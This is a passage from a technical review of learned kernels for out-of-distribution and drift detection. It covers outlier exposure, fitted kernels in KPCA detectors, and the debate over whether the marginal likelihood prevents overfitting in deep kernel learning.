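The software company Seldon includes the method in Alibi Detect, a library for detecting drift, or changes in a model's inputs over time. According to the library's guide page *Learned Kernel*, the detector trains a new kernel for each batch it tests. By default, the *alibi_detect.cd.keops.learned_kernel module* uses 75% of the data for training and 100 shuffles for the test. A batch of 100 inputs therefore leaves only 25 for the test.

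The library's suggested kernel is a sum rather than a product:

k(x, x′) = (1 − ε) κ(h(x), h(x′)) + ε q(x, x′).

The guide's example sets ε to 0.01, so two inputs with the same features have a similarity of at least 0.99, however far apart the raw inputs are. In the version by Liu and colleagues, that similarity would fall towards zero as the raw inputs moved further apart. The sum still guarantees that the test can detect any difference with unlimited data, but it gives much less protection against feature collapse.

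### From a batch to a single input

An OOD detector usually has to judge each input as it arrives. It can't train a kernel on one input and then test that same input, so it needs contrasting data from another source before deployment. This data is a substitute for the shift the detector has to detect, whereas a batch test can train on the shift itself.

After training, the detector can score a single input by its kernel density, because MMD reduces to this for a batch of one. It then compares the score with those of held-out ID inputs, in place of the permutation test. A 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to the usual 95% threshold.

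A batch can also reveal shifts that are too small to detect in single inputs. If a shift lowers the average of normally distributed scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUROC for single inputs is only 56%. But the average over 400 inputs moves by four standard errors, which a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect about 99% of the time. The deep kernel's 74.4% power on CIFAR-10.1 therefore does not mean it could tell whether a single image came from CIFAR-10.1.

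### Real and synthetic outliers

Outlier exposure is the usual way to supply the contrast for single inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a penalty to the model's ordinary training loss:

E[L(f(x), y) + λ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y)],

where x is an ID input with label y, x′ is an auxiliary outlier and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary outliers must not overlap with the OOD data used for testing. The paper reports that what the model learns from them carries over to unseen kinds of outlier.

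Outliers can also be synthetic. *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty* (2023) mentions unrelated real datasets and generated noise as possible sources. Some criteria for choosing the SVDD kernel width use uniform noise, but filling a high-dimensional space with it takes an enormous number of points. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), Zhu, Yu and colleagues optimise real outliers in several steps to create new ones that lie beyond the originals.

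Most of this work trains classifiers, but Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, trained what amounts to a deep kernel. Their hypersphere classifier estimates the probability that an input is normal as

l(x) = exp(−‖h(x)‖²).

This is a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 between the input's features and a fixed centre at the origin. The loss is ‖h(x)‖² for a normal input and −log(1 − exp(−‖h(x)‖²)) for an outlier. An outlier's loss is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre and 0.05 at a squared distance of 3. Training therefore pulls normal inputs towards the centre and pushes outliers away until their loss is small. Without outliers, the network could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the centre.

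*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) tested this detector on CIFAR-10. It treated one class at a time as normal and the other nine as test anomalies, and trained with a large collection of small web images as outliers. The average AUROC was 94.5% with the Gaussian form and 92.5% with a Laplacian one. A smoother function of distance, the pseudo-Huber loss, gave 96.1%, so the hand-picked form of the kernel still mattered. The detector scored well without training on labelled examples of the test anomalies, but CIFAR-10's images came from the same web collection as the training outliers, so the outliers probably resembled the test anomalies closely.

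Liznerski and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier needed only 256 random outliers to beat the previous best results on an ImageNet version of this task. A single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%, though in practice someone would have to know which one to choose. The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when they were not very informative. One likely reason is that the ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary in feature space, while the Gaussian score accepts only features near the centre.

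There seems to be no comparable study of a GP whose kernel was trained against outliers. The closest work is by Kristiadi and colleagues, who developed ways to add outlier exposure to Bayesian neural networks. Chen and colleagues fitted their GP detector to ID data alone because real applications do not always have OOD samples for training.

### When the contrast is the wrong one

A kernel trained against one set of outliers may miss other kinds of OOD input. Training can teach it to discount any feature in which those outliers match the ID data, even if that feature would have revealed a different OOD input. Kernels fitted to labels or logits can also discount useful features, whereas a hand-set kernel with equal lengthscales would still use them.

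*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) formalizes the distinction by defining one risk for auxiliary outliers and another for real ones. Training lowers the first in the hope that the second will fall too. Liznerski and colleagues found that this does not always work when the task is to tell textures apart or to find defects in photographs of manufactured parts. Random natural images were not very informative outliers for either task. A scratched screw looks far more like an intact screw than like a random photograph, so a network can learn to reject the photograph without learning anything about scratches.

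Training several kernels is one possible answer. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that kernels trained together can become near-duplicates. They therefore combine the kernels' MMD estimates, collected in a vector U, as

T = n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U,

where Σ is the covariance that the estimates, multiplied by n, would have if the distributions were the same. Dividing by the covariance discounts evidence that two kernels share. In one of their examples, adding a weaker but less similar kernel to the first raised power more than adding a stronger, similar one. But all the kernels still train on the same two samples, so T encourages them to find different aspects of one contrast. It gives them no information about a shift that those samples do not contain.

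Tian and colleagues avoid training on a particular shift. They combine several scores fitted to ID data, including kernel similarities to selected training points, and weight each score by

w = δ / v,

where δ is how much the score changes when they slightly perturb ID inputs, and v is how much its average varies between small ID batches. This resembles the power criterion, with the perturbed inputs as an artificial second sample. On the adversarial images, the combined test had a power of 96.6% with four queries, compared with 51.9% for the median-heuristic kernel. On Blob with 50 queries, the weighting raised power from 66.1% to 82.4%.

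Tian and colleagues also tested three of the scores separately on four synthetic shifts. The Mahalanobis score was best on three shifts and a local-density score was best on the fourth, but only by 44.7% to 44.4%, so this is weak evidence that different shifts need different scores. The evidence for combining scores is stronger, because the combination beat the best single score on all four shifts, by 5 to 12 percentage points. These gains are for batches of 50, and they did not report how well the combination ranks single inputs.

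## Whether fitted kernels detect better than hand-tuned ones

A fair test of learning changes only how the kernel gets its parameters and keeps the network, features, detection score and OOD sets the same. Much of the evidence for learned kernels doesn't meet this standard. Wilson and colleagues measured prediction error rather than detection, and van Amersfoort and colleagues changed the network along with the kernel. Fang and colleagues come closer in an appendix to the extended KPCA paper, where they return to the question they had left open in 2024 and fit the kernel of their own detector.

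### Four learned versions of one detector

The test uses the same ResNet50 features, with ImageNet-1K as ID data, and the same four OOD sets as the main experiments. Fang and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the kernel and one replacement for it:

- **Reweighted RFF** uses Sinha and Duchi's alignment method to select the random features that agree best with the class labels. Fang and colleagues extended the method from two classes to 1,000. For lack of memory they ran it on a random 10% of the training features, and it kept 1,961 random features.
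- **GP-fitted RFF** learns the Gaussian kernel's parameters by training a GP classifier on the normalised features, then uses 2,048 random features for the learned kernel.
- **GP-fitted Nyström** also takes its kernel from a GP classifier but uses 2,048 landmarks.
- **The shallow autoencoder** has no kernel. One two-layer network encodes the features, another reconstructs them, and the reconstruction error gives the score.

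The figures are percentages averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Version | Mapped dimensions | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFF, hand-tuned | 4,096 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| RFF, reweighted | 1,961 | 46.59 | 87.85 |
| RFF, GP-fitted | 2,048 | 42.36 | 89.84 |
| Nyström, hand-tuned | 2,048 | 38.15 | 91.02 |
| Nyström, GP-fitted | 2,048 | 32.34 | 92.51 |
| Shallow autoencoder | 2,048 | 60.18 | 82.79 |

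Fitting the kernel with a GP lowers FPR95 by 6.2 points with RFF and 5.8 points with Nyström. The best version still accepts almost a third of the OOD images. Reweighting lowers FPR95 by only 2.0 points, perhaps because it can only choose among frequencies already drawn from a hand-set kernel, whereas the GP can change the kernel's width.

The autoencoder does worse than even the cosine kernel alone, which has an FPR95 of 58.40%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which rewards reconstructing ID features accurately, not separating them from OOD ones. But PCA has the same objective, so this can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder's formula uses raw features rather than normalised ones, so plain PCA, at 84.41%, is the closer comparison. The autoencoder also has as many mapped dimensions as ResNet50 has penultimate features, so it could in principle learn to copy every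 input, whether ID or OOD. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against learned representations.

### What the Gaussian process learned

The GP-fitted versions keep the ResNet50 fixed and set the kernel's parameters by maximising the ELBO of a GP that predicts the ImageNet labels. KPCA then uses these parameters but no other part of the GP.

Fang and colleagues name this variant after deep kernel learning, but they keep the network frozen and fit only the kernel, so its success does not show that training the two together would help. Joint training may even require tighter limits on the kernel's width, or lengthscale. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* trains both together and starts the lengthscale at the median distance between features. A narrow prior, with a variance of 0.01, keeps it close to that value, which the paper reports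 was important for avoiding feature collapse. Frozen features cannot collapse any further, so Fang and colleagues could optimise the width without that risk.

Class labels may lead to a good width for detection because the width that is best for classification may also make the principal components follow the class clusters closely. A very wide kernel blurs neighbouring classes together, and with a very narrow one an image provides almost no information about others of its class, so the best width for classification lies near the size of a class cluster. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) similarly picks the width that gives a kernel classifier the best cross-validated accuracy, and states the assumption that this width will also suit OOD detection.

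The appendix doesn't list the kernel parameters that the GP fitted, and the meaning of the result depends on them. If the GP fitted only γ, the same γ set by hand would do exactly as well. (This holds even if the GP also fitted an overall scale, because multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change KPCA's ranking.) The 5.8-point difference would then mostly measure how far the hand search fell short. That is plausible, because the Nyström version is sensitive to γ and a coarse search could have missed the best value.

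If the GP fitted one lengthscale per feature instead, it had 2,048 lengthscales to adjust, far more than anyone could tune by hand. The gain would then suggest that fitting can find kernels that hand-tuning can't.

It is unclear from the paper whether OOD test data influenced the hand-tuned γ, but fitting with the ELBO requires only ID images and their labels. A user with no OOD examples could run the same fit and, on this benchmark, would get a better detector than the hand-tuned one. That user would still have to decide how much variance KPCA should keep. Fang and colleagues do not say in the appendix how they decided this for the fitted versions, so OOD data could have influenced that choice.

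### How firm the six points are

All of these numbers come from the research group that designed the detector, and the table has no error bars. With 10,000 test images, chance in which images were selected would move an FPR95 of 38% by only about half a point. But the random frequencies in RFF could account for the two-point gain from reweighting, and GP training usually involves randomness too. A six-point gap is harder to explain by chance, especially with Nyström, where the rule for choosing landmarks isn't random.

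In the RFF comparison, the hand-tuned kernel has about twice as many random features as the fitted ones. This probably puts the fitted kernels at a disadvantage, because Fang and colleagues found that detection improves as the number of features grows. With equal numbers of features, the gap might be wider. The Nyström comparison uses 2,048 landmarks for both hand-tuned and fitted kernels.

The appendix reports only averages for the fitted kernels, which can hide worse results on individual datasets. When Fang and colleagues moved the hand-tuned Nyström version to a contrastively trained ResNet50, its average FPR95 improved greatly, but its FPR95 on Textures worsened from 13.16% to 24.49%. Fitting the kernel may also improve the average while worsening results on some datasets. The test includes no near-OOD set, so it doesn't show whether a fitted kernel helps with inputs that closely resemble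 the training data. It also covers only ResNet50, although fitting may help more on the ViT classifier, where the hand-tuned kernel did worst against its rivals.

The baseline, at least, seems easy to reproduce. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reran plain PCA with ImageNet-1K and the same four OOD sets and got an average of 84.36%, almost the same as the 84.41% that Fang and colleagues reported. That agreement supports the test set-up but is not evidence about the fitted kernels, which need their own rerun, preferably by another group.

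### Gains from other changes

Fang and colleagues also changed other parts of the same detector, so we can compare the gain from fitting with the effects of those changes. All figures are average FPR95 in percent.

| Change | Before | After | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the kernel, RFF | 48.60 | 42.36 | 6.2 |
| Fit the kernel, Nyström | 38.15 | 32.34 | 5.8 |
| Use low-confidence landmarks instead of uniform ones | 49.94 | 38.15 | 11.8 |
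| Use a contrastively trained network, Nyström | 38.15 | 20.09 | 18.1 |

Choosing better landmarks gained twice as much as fitting the kernel, and it needs only a pass over the training data and a sort by confidence. Changing the network gained three times as much as fitting the kernel. The same change on CIFAR-10 lowered the Nyström version's FPR95 from 25.73% to 7.64%, also a drop of 18 points. Much of the gain from changing the network does not depend on the Gaussian kernel, since the nearest-neighbour detector improved by 15.5 points on the contrastively trained ResNet50.

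Contrastive training is in a sense kernel learning too, although its objective uses neither KPCA nor OOD data. It is probably worth trying before fitting γ if the classifier can be retrained. Fitting γ is more attractive when the classifier can't be changed.

The gains from fitting a kernel and from contrastive training may not be additive. Fang and colleagues did not report results for a fitted kernel on the contrastively trained network, where a hand-tuned kernel already rejects 80% of OOD inputs. Fitting might improve detection only slightly there, or it might help more because the features are better.

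### A likelihood that always prefers a wider kernel

Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, also fitted kernel widths on frozen features and tested on the same four OOD sets. Their features come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each ImageNet class, they trained a GP with a Gaussian kernel on 16 images, giving every image the target 1. A second GP for each class uses text prompts. The detector combines the two GPs, giving the image GP a weight of only 0.15, then adjusts its confidence according to how much the GP variance differs between classes.

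For each class, a grid search tries 39 lengthscales and picks the one with the highest marginal likelihood, skipping any whose log marginal likelihood exceeds a cap τ. Saito and colleagues added the cap to limit overfitting, but in effect it also limits the kernel's width. Since every target is 1, a constant function fits them perfectly, and the likelihood tends to rise as the kernel widens. The search should therefore end at or near the widest kernel on the grid if there is no cap. The cap stops it roughly where the log likelihood reaches τ, so setting τ amounts to setting the width by hand.

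A simplified case shows which width each cap implies. Suppose that all 16 images in a class have the same similarity r to one another. With negligible noise and the best overall scale for the kernel, the log marginal likelihood is

L = −22.7 + 7.5 log[(1 + 15r)/(1 − r)].

This grows without limit as r approaches 1. Setting L equal to τ gives the similarities in the second column below. The FPR95 and AUROC values are the reported averages, in percent.

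| Cap τ | Implied similarity r | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.22 | 33.43 | 93.08 |
| −5 (default) | 0.37 | 30.23 | 93.58 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 29.99 | 93.55 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 33.29 | 93.02 |
| None | close to 1 | 33.12 | 92.93 |

Intermediate widths beat the width with the highest likelihood by about three points. Without a cap, the GP adds almost nothing to LoCoOp, the method used in this test to learn text prompts from a few images per class. LoCoOp alone has an FPR95 of 33.38%. The default cap corresponds to a similarity of 0.37, the same value that one version of the median heuristic assigns to two points at the median distance. That heuristic might therefore have done as well as the capped search, but Saito and colleagues did not include a fixed lengthscale. They also compared the caps on the OOD test sets themselves, which favours whichever cap came out best.

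These results don't contradict those of Fang and colleagues, because the targets differ. When a GP is trained to separate 1,000 classes, its likelihood falls if the kernel becomes too wide, but a GP with constant targets has no such penalty. The benefit of fitting therefore depends on whether the objective penalises a bad width.

### Learned weights on identical features

An older comparison concerns the weights in a sum of kernels. *ℓₚ-Norm Multiple Kernel One-Class Fisher Null-Space* (2020) runs each image through seven pre-trained networks and puts a Gaussian kernel on each network's features. A kernel regression learns to output 1 for every normal image, and an input whose output is far from 1 counts as anomalous. The weight of kernel j is

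wⱼ ∝ (αᵀKⱼα)^(1/(p−1)),

where α holds the regression coefficients and Kⱼ is the kernel matrix. As p approaches 1, a single kernel takes all the weight. When p is very large, the weights are nearly equal.

Replacing equal weights with learned ones in the same detector raised AUROC from 94.7% to 96.2% on photographs of abnormal objects, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. On MNIST, with one digit at a time as the normal class, AUROC rose from 97.9% to 98.7%. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, it rose only from 99.3% to 99.5%, a difference well within the spread. Learned weights also did better on all nine small benchmark datasets, by 0.4 to 15 points, though these results varied a lot between runs.

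However, the comparison gives learning an advantage. The experiments chose p on a validation set, and the candidates included p = 10⁶, which gives practically equal weights. The learned version could therefore use the same weighting as its rival whenever that looked better. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the validation set contained anomalies from the same classes as the test anomalies, which an OOD detector would not normally have. When most of the six kernels in that test came from random noise, the p = 1 version sometimes put all its weight on a noise kernel, and its AUROC fell close to chance. The p = 2 version performed much better.

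There is also evidence that a hand-set Gaussian kernel can be a poor baseline. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reimplemented KPCA to predict when image classifiers fail under a shift, which is a different task from OOD detection. As part of a combined score, the cosine-Gaussian kernel did worse than the plain cosine kernel on every network. In principle, the cosine-Gaussian kernel should rarely do worse if its width is well chosen, because KPCA with a very small γ gives nearly the same ranking as the cosine kernel. Either the width did not suit the task or the random features approximated the kernel too roughly. Such a baseline is easier for a fitted kernel to beat than a carefully tuned one.

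### An experiment to separate better tuning from better kernels

To settle the question, someone would have to compare several ways of setting the kernel on the same frozen features, with the same landmarks and the same rule for how much variance KPCA keeps:

| Kernel | Data used to set it |
|---|---|
| One γ from the median heuristic | ID features |
| One γ, hand-tuned | OOD sets kept apart from the test sets |
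| One γ, fitted by the ELBO | ID features and labels |
| One lengthscale per feature, fitted by the ELBO | ID features and labels |
| The single γ that does best in the test | The test sets themselves |

The last row shows the best detection any single width could achieve, though it is not a usable detector. If the kernel with one lengthscale per feature consistently beats it, fitting improves detection beyond what any hand-set width can. If the fitted kernels only match the hand-tuned γ, fitting saves work and removes the need for OOD examples but does not improve detection.

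A fair comparison requires a thorough search over the hand-tuned kernel's settings. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tunes the kernel width, the number of landmarks (2,000 to 5,000) and the retained variance (85% to 99%) together. That range stops just where the Nyström version starts to work well, so a similar search should go higher.

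The experiment should repeat every random step with several seeds and give results for each OOD set, including near-OOD ones. It should also cover a contrastively trained network and a ViT. Fine-tuning the network jointly with the kernel, from the same starting weights, would show how much changing the features improves detection over fitting the kernel alone.

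## Whether the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting

A deep kernel has more room to overfit than a kernel with a single width because it has a network of adjustable weights. Its supporters still expect little overfitting because they train it by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP gives to the training targets. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argued that this does not prevent overfitting when the kernel has many parameters. The originators of DKL disagreed in a reply published in September 2025.

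The marginal likelihood is expected to prevent overfitting through a form of Occam's razor. A model's probabilities over all possible datasets add up to one, so a model that could produce almost any dataset must give each one a low probability. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of data on a straight line. A straight-line model and a polynomial with 100 terms can both fit the data perfectly, but the straight-line model has the higher marginal likelihood because it could have produced far fewer other datasets.

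This reasoning applies when the models being compared are fixed in advance. If an optimiser can adapt the model to the data, it may find one that assigns almost all its probability to the training targets. Such a model has a very high marginal likelihood but predicts new data badly. The dispute is about whether a deep kernel is flexible enough for this to happen.

### Deep kernels that overfitted

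Ober and colleagues began with a dataset of 200 training points and one input variable. A GP with an ordinary Gaussian kernel fitted the data with a smooth curve. A deep kernel with two hidden layers produced a jagged curve that extrapolated badly beyond the data. The same network without a GP, trained on squared error for the same number of steps, overfitted less. The deep kernel's correlations were close to one across the whole input range. Runs that ended with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood, so maximizing it seemed to encourage these high correlations.

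They then tested five standard regression datasets. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test targets, which is higher for better predictions and falls sharply when a model is confident and wrong. "Full" means that each training step used all the data, and "mini" that it used a small random batch.

| Dataset | GP, ordinary kernel | Network, full | Deep kernel, full | Network, mini | Deep kernel, mini |
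|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.14 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel did worse than the ordinary network on Energy, Power and Protein, but better on Kin40K. Both models failed on Boston, the network more severely. The poor results came mostly from overconfidence, as the two models' typical prediction errors never differed by more than 0.02 on targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

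Boston also shows that the marginal likelihood can rank models very badly. The log marginal likelihood per training point was 2.47 for the deep kernel and −1.66 for the ordinary GP (strictly, a lower bound for the GP), so by this measure one would choose the deep kernel. But the deep kernel overfit severely, with a log-likelihood of 2.72 on the training data and −67.55 on the test data. The ordinary GP scored −0.34 and −0.33, so it showed no sign of overfitting.

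The problem also appeared in classification. On 5,000 MNIST digits, Ober and colleagues started several models from the same trained network. Further training with the ELBO made the deep kernel overfit significantly, while a GP on the frozen network had the best test accuracy by a small margin. They explain that further training can barely reduce an ordinary network's classification loss once it is near zero, but the ELBO also contains a complexity term that the optimiser can keep improving by making the training points more alike.

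### Why the data-fit term becomes constant

The 2021 explanation starts from a kernel with an adjustable overall scale, the signal variance σ_f². Write the kernel matrix as K = σ_f²K̂ and let B = K̂ + (σ²/σ_f²)I, so that K + σ²I = σ_f²B. The log marginal likelihood of n targets is then

L = −(n/2) log σ_f² − ½ log|B| − yᵀB⁻¹y/(2σ_f²) − (n/2) log 2π.

The third term measures data fit, and the first two make up the complexity term. Holding B fixed and setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives

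σ̂_f² = yᵀB⁻¹y/n.

Substituting this value into the data-fit term cancels yᵀB⁻¹y and leaves −n/2. At the optimum, the data-fit term is therefore the same for every kernel with an adjustable scale, however well the kernel suits the data. This matches the experiments with 200 points, where the term settled near −100 in all five training runs.

Ober and colleagues conclude that any difference in marginal likelihood between trained kernels must come from the complexity term. The optimiser can improve that term by lowering σ_f² or the determinant |B|. They argue that it has little freedom to lower σ_f² without harming the fit, so it mainly lowers |B|. A flexible kernel can therefore raise the marginal likelihood by correlating all the points, including unrelated ones.

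### The reply from the originators

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the algebra but not the conclusion. The best signal variance depends on the other kernel parameters through B, so it changes whenever they change. Putting its formula into the whole expression gives

L = −(n/2) log(yᵀB⁻¹y/n) − ½ log|B| − n/2 − (n/2) log 2π.

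The first term of L contains yᵀB⁻¹y again, now inside a logarithm. A kernel that fits the targets poorly makes this quantity large and lowers L, so data fit still affects the choice of kernel even though the third term is constant.

They further object that an ordinary Gaussian kernel can also shrink the determinant by using a very long lengthscale. If nothing limited the lengthscale, almost every GP would fit its data with a nearly straight line, which does not happen in practice.

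Lotfi and colleagues, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the reply, had found a mild version of this tendency. They generated 100 datasets from a GP with a lengthscale of 4 and fitted the lengthscale by marginal likelihood. With fewer than about 20 points, the fitted values were consistently too long, but the bias disappeared with more data. The marginal likelihood can therefore favour too much correlation even with an ordinary kernel, though a modest amount of data corrects this. A deep kernel can overcorrelate the data in far more ways.

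The reply contains no new experiments and does not explain the results on the five datasets. It shows that the 2021 argument does not prove over-correlation, but not that over-correlation does not happen.

### Two points and one correlation

The smallest possible case shows how far each side is right. Take two noise-free training points and let the optimiser choose their correlation ρ freely. Before scaling, each point has a variance of 1. Then |B| = 1 − ρ², and the best signal variance is

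σ̂_f² = (y₁² + y₂² − 2ρy₁y₂) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

The log marginal likelihood becomes

L = −log σ̂_f² − ½ log(1 − ρ²) − 2.84.

| ρ | −½ log(1 − ρ²) | L, targets 1 and 1 | L, targets 1 and 0.5 | L, targets 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.84 | −2.37 | −2.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −2.29 | −2.00 | −3.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | −1.74 | −1.86 | −3.94 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | −0.19 | −2.76 | −5.49 |
| 0.9999 | 4.26 | 2.11 | −5.02 | −7.79 |

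The second column is the determinant term of L. It favours more correlation whatever the targets are, so optimising it alone would make every pair of points perfectly correlated.

For targets 1 and 0.5, however, L peaks at ρ = 0.8. At higher correlations, the points are nearly identical under the kernel, so explaining the difference between their targets requires a huge signal variance. The best σ_f² rises from 0.625 at ρ = 0.8 to 625 at ρ = 0.9999, and the logarithm of that increase outweighs the gain from the determinant. For targets 1 and −1, L is higher when the correlation is negative. A Gaussian kernel cannot produce a negative correlation, so maximising L moves the points far apart. Wilson and colleagues are right that data fit restrains the kernel.

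With equal targets, such as 1 and 1, this restraint disappears, and L rises without limit as ρ approaches 1. Noise makes the maximum finite, but it still occurs at ρ = 1. In a classification dataset, thousands of training images share each label, so maximizing L favors a flexible network that maps the images within a class to the same point. This need not harm predictions for familiar images, but no term in L depends on which other inputs are mapped there.

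The optimum at 0.8 also depends on both points having the same variance. Lotfi and colleagues note that without constraints, the best covariance matrix is the one computed from the targets. For two points, that means a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, even for targets 1 and 0.5. A Gaussian kernel on network features keeps the variances equal, which is a limited safeguard. Networks also share their weights across all inputs, so they can't set each correlation separately as this example allows. How closely a given network approaches the unconstrained solution must therefore be tested experimentally.

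### Small batches and frozen networks

Training on small batches improved the deep kernel on all five regression datasets. Ober and colleagues attribute this to the noise in gradients computed from random subsets of the data, which is known to help ordinary networks generalise. They conclude that DKL succeeds in practice because of this noise rather than a better marginal likelihood.

On Boston and Energy, the switch to small batches also replaced exact GP inference with an approximation based on 100 inducing points, which may explain some of the improvement. On the other three datasets, both versions used 1,000 inducing points, and small batches still raised the test log-likelihood, for example from −1.86 to −1.29 on Protein. Even with small batches, the deep kernel did not beat the ordinary GP on Boston or Protein.

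Ober and colleagues also varied the batch size on two image tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 and predicting people's ages from photographs in UTKFace. After training a network, they continued training it alone, put a GP on the frozen network, or fine-tuned the network and the GP together. With data augmentation (randomly cropped and mirrored training images), the starting networks had test log-likelihoods of −1.03 on UTKFace and −0.70 on CIFAR-10.

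| Further training | UTKFace, batch 100 | UTKFace, batch 200 | CIFAR-10, batch 100 | CIFAR-10, batch 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | −1.22 | −2.72 | −0.90 | −1.38 |
| GP on frozen network | −0.92 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| Joint fine-tuning | −0.76 | −1.55 | −0.64 | −0.84 |

Joint fine-tuning gave the best result on both tasks when batches were small. Larger batches raised the ELBO further but left the model worse than the network it started from. The GP on a frozen network showed no such decline.

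The plain network deteriorated even more with larger batches, so the problem was not specific to the ELBO. The fine-tuned deep kernel still beat the network trained alone in all four columns. The CIFAR-10 runs took the same number of steps at both batch sizes, so training with batches of 500 used each image five times as often. Some of the overfitting may come from that repetition rather than from the loss of gradient noise.

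Wilson and colleagues write that small batches are often unnecessary and that DKL regularly performs well with full batches, including on small datasets. They recommend choosing between end-to-end training, fine-tuning and freezing according to the application. This advice is sensible, but it implies that the marginal likelihood alone does not make the choice of training method safe.

### Averaging over many networks

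A fully Bayesian treatment draws many sets of weights that are plausible given the data and averages their predictions, rather than looking for one best set. The two-point example shows why this helps. With targets 1 and 1, maximisation drives ρ to 1. If ρ has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and σ_f² stays at its best value for each ρ, the likelihood-weighted average of ρ is only 0.5, because the values near 1 have the highest likelihood but occupy a small part of the range.

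On the 200-point problem, Ober and colleagues sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally intensive method. The overfitting disappeared, and uncertainty outside the data was even greater than under the ordinary Gaussian kernel. An OOD detector needs this behaviour, though the evidence here is a plot of one small dataset, not a detection test.

For images, they used a sampler that needs less computation and adds noise to ordinary gradient steps. Without data augmentation, this gave the deep kernel a test log-likelihood of 0.42 on UTKFace, compared with −4.74 for joint fine-tuning with batches of 100. Sampling the weights of the plain network gave 0.39, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging over sampled weights rather than from the GP. On CIFAR-10, the deep kernel's log-likelihood barely changed, from −1.13 to −1.11, but it was still well above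 the sampled plain network's −1.89.

Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, draws the general lesson that it is better to average over as many parameters as possible than to optimise them. Averaging slows prediction, however. These image models averaged 50 sampled networks, which gives up the deep kernel's speed advantage. An ensemble of five would need a tenth of the computation.

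### Dropping the early predictions

Lotfi and colleagues change the objective instead. The log marginal likelihood is a sum of predictions made one training point at a time, each using only the points before it:

log p(y) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The early terms measure how well the model predicts from almost no data, which matters little for its performance after training. The conditional marginal likelihood drops the first m − 1 terms and keeps the rest:

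log p(y_m, …, y_n | y₁, …, y_{m−1}).

In the DKL experiments on regression datasets, m was 90% of the training data. The conditional marginal likelihood gave lower test errors when training data were scarce, and the gap closed as the data grew. It also gave lower errors when a deep kernel trained on one task was adapted to a related one, such as moving from one collection of handwritten characters to another or estimating the head angles of unfamiliar people.

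Lotfi and colleagues attribute these gains to less underfitting, which arises when a good kernel scores badly on the ordinary objective, and so is not chosen, because it predicts the earliest points poorly. They do not claim that the conditional objective prevents overfitting, and the gains do not show that it does. The optimiser can still fit the held-out points under this objective.

With only two points, the conditional marginal likelihood can overfit more than the ordinary one. If the targets are 1 and 0.5 and we score only the prediction of the second from the first, a correlation of 0.5 predicts the second target exactly. The optimiser can then make that prediction arbitrarily confident by shrinking the signal variance towards zero. The ordinary marginal likelihood prevents this because it also scores the first target, which a tiny signal variance makes extremely improbable. Lotfi and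 colleagues have good reason to discard the early terms, but those terms also provide some protection. With many held-out points, no single kernel is likely to predict them all exactly, so the danger is much smaller in practice.

### Guidance from an infinitely wide network

Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023), in *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, tested a similar objective that scores only held-out points. They report that models trained with it still overfit and are overconfident. They address this by training the deep kernel to imitate a second model.

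As the layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, the functions it produces follow a GP whose kernel has a known formula. This kernel has only a few parameters, so it can't bend itself around the training targets. Its uncertainty is fairly reliable, but its predictions are often worse than those of an ordinary trained network, especially for images. Guided deep kernel learning takes its confidence from this GP and its predictions mainly from the data:

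1. Split the training data at random into two parts.
2. Condition both the deep kernel and the infinite-width GP on the first part.
3. For each point in the second part, compute the two models' distributions for the function value f, called q(f) and p(f).
4. Update the deep kernel to reduce E_q[−log p(y | f)] + β KL(q(f) ‖ p(f)).
5. Repeat with a new split.

The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second rewards agreement with the guide. Setting β to zero removes the guide, and a very large β makes the deep kernel copy it. After training, the guide is no longer needed and prediction is as fast as in ordinary DKL.

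However, the penalty is asymmetric. When the two means agree, the divergence is 1.8 if the deep kernel's variance is 100 times too small and 47 if it is 100 times too large. The guide therefore discourages underconfidence much more strongly than overconfidence, even though it is meant to correct overconfidence.

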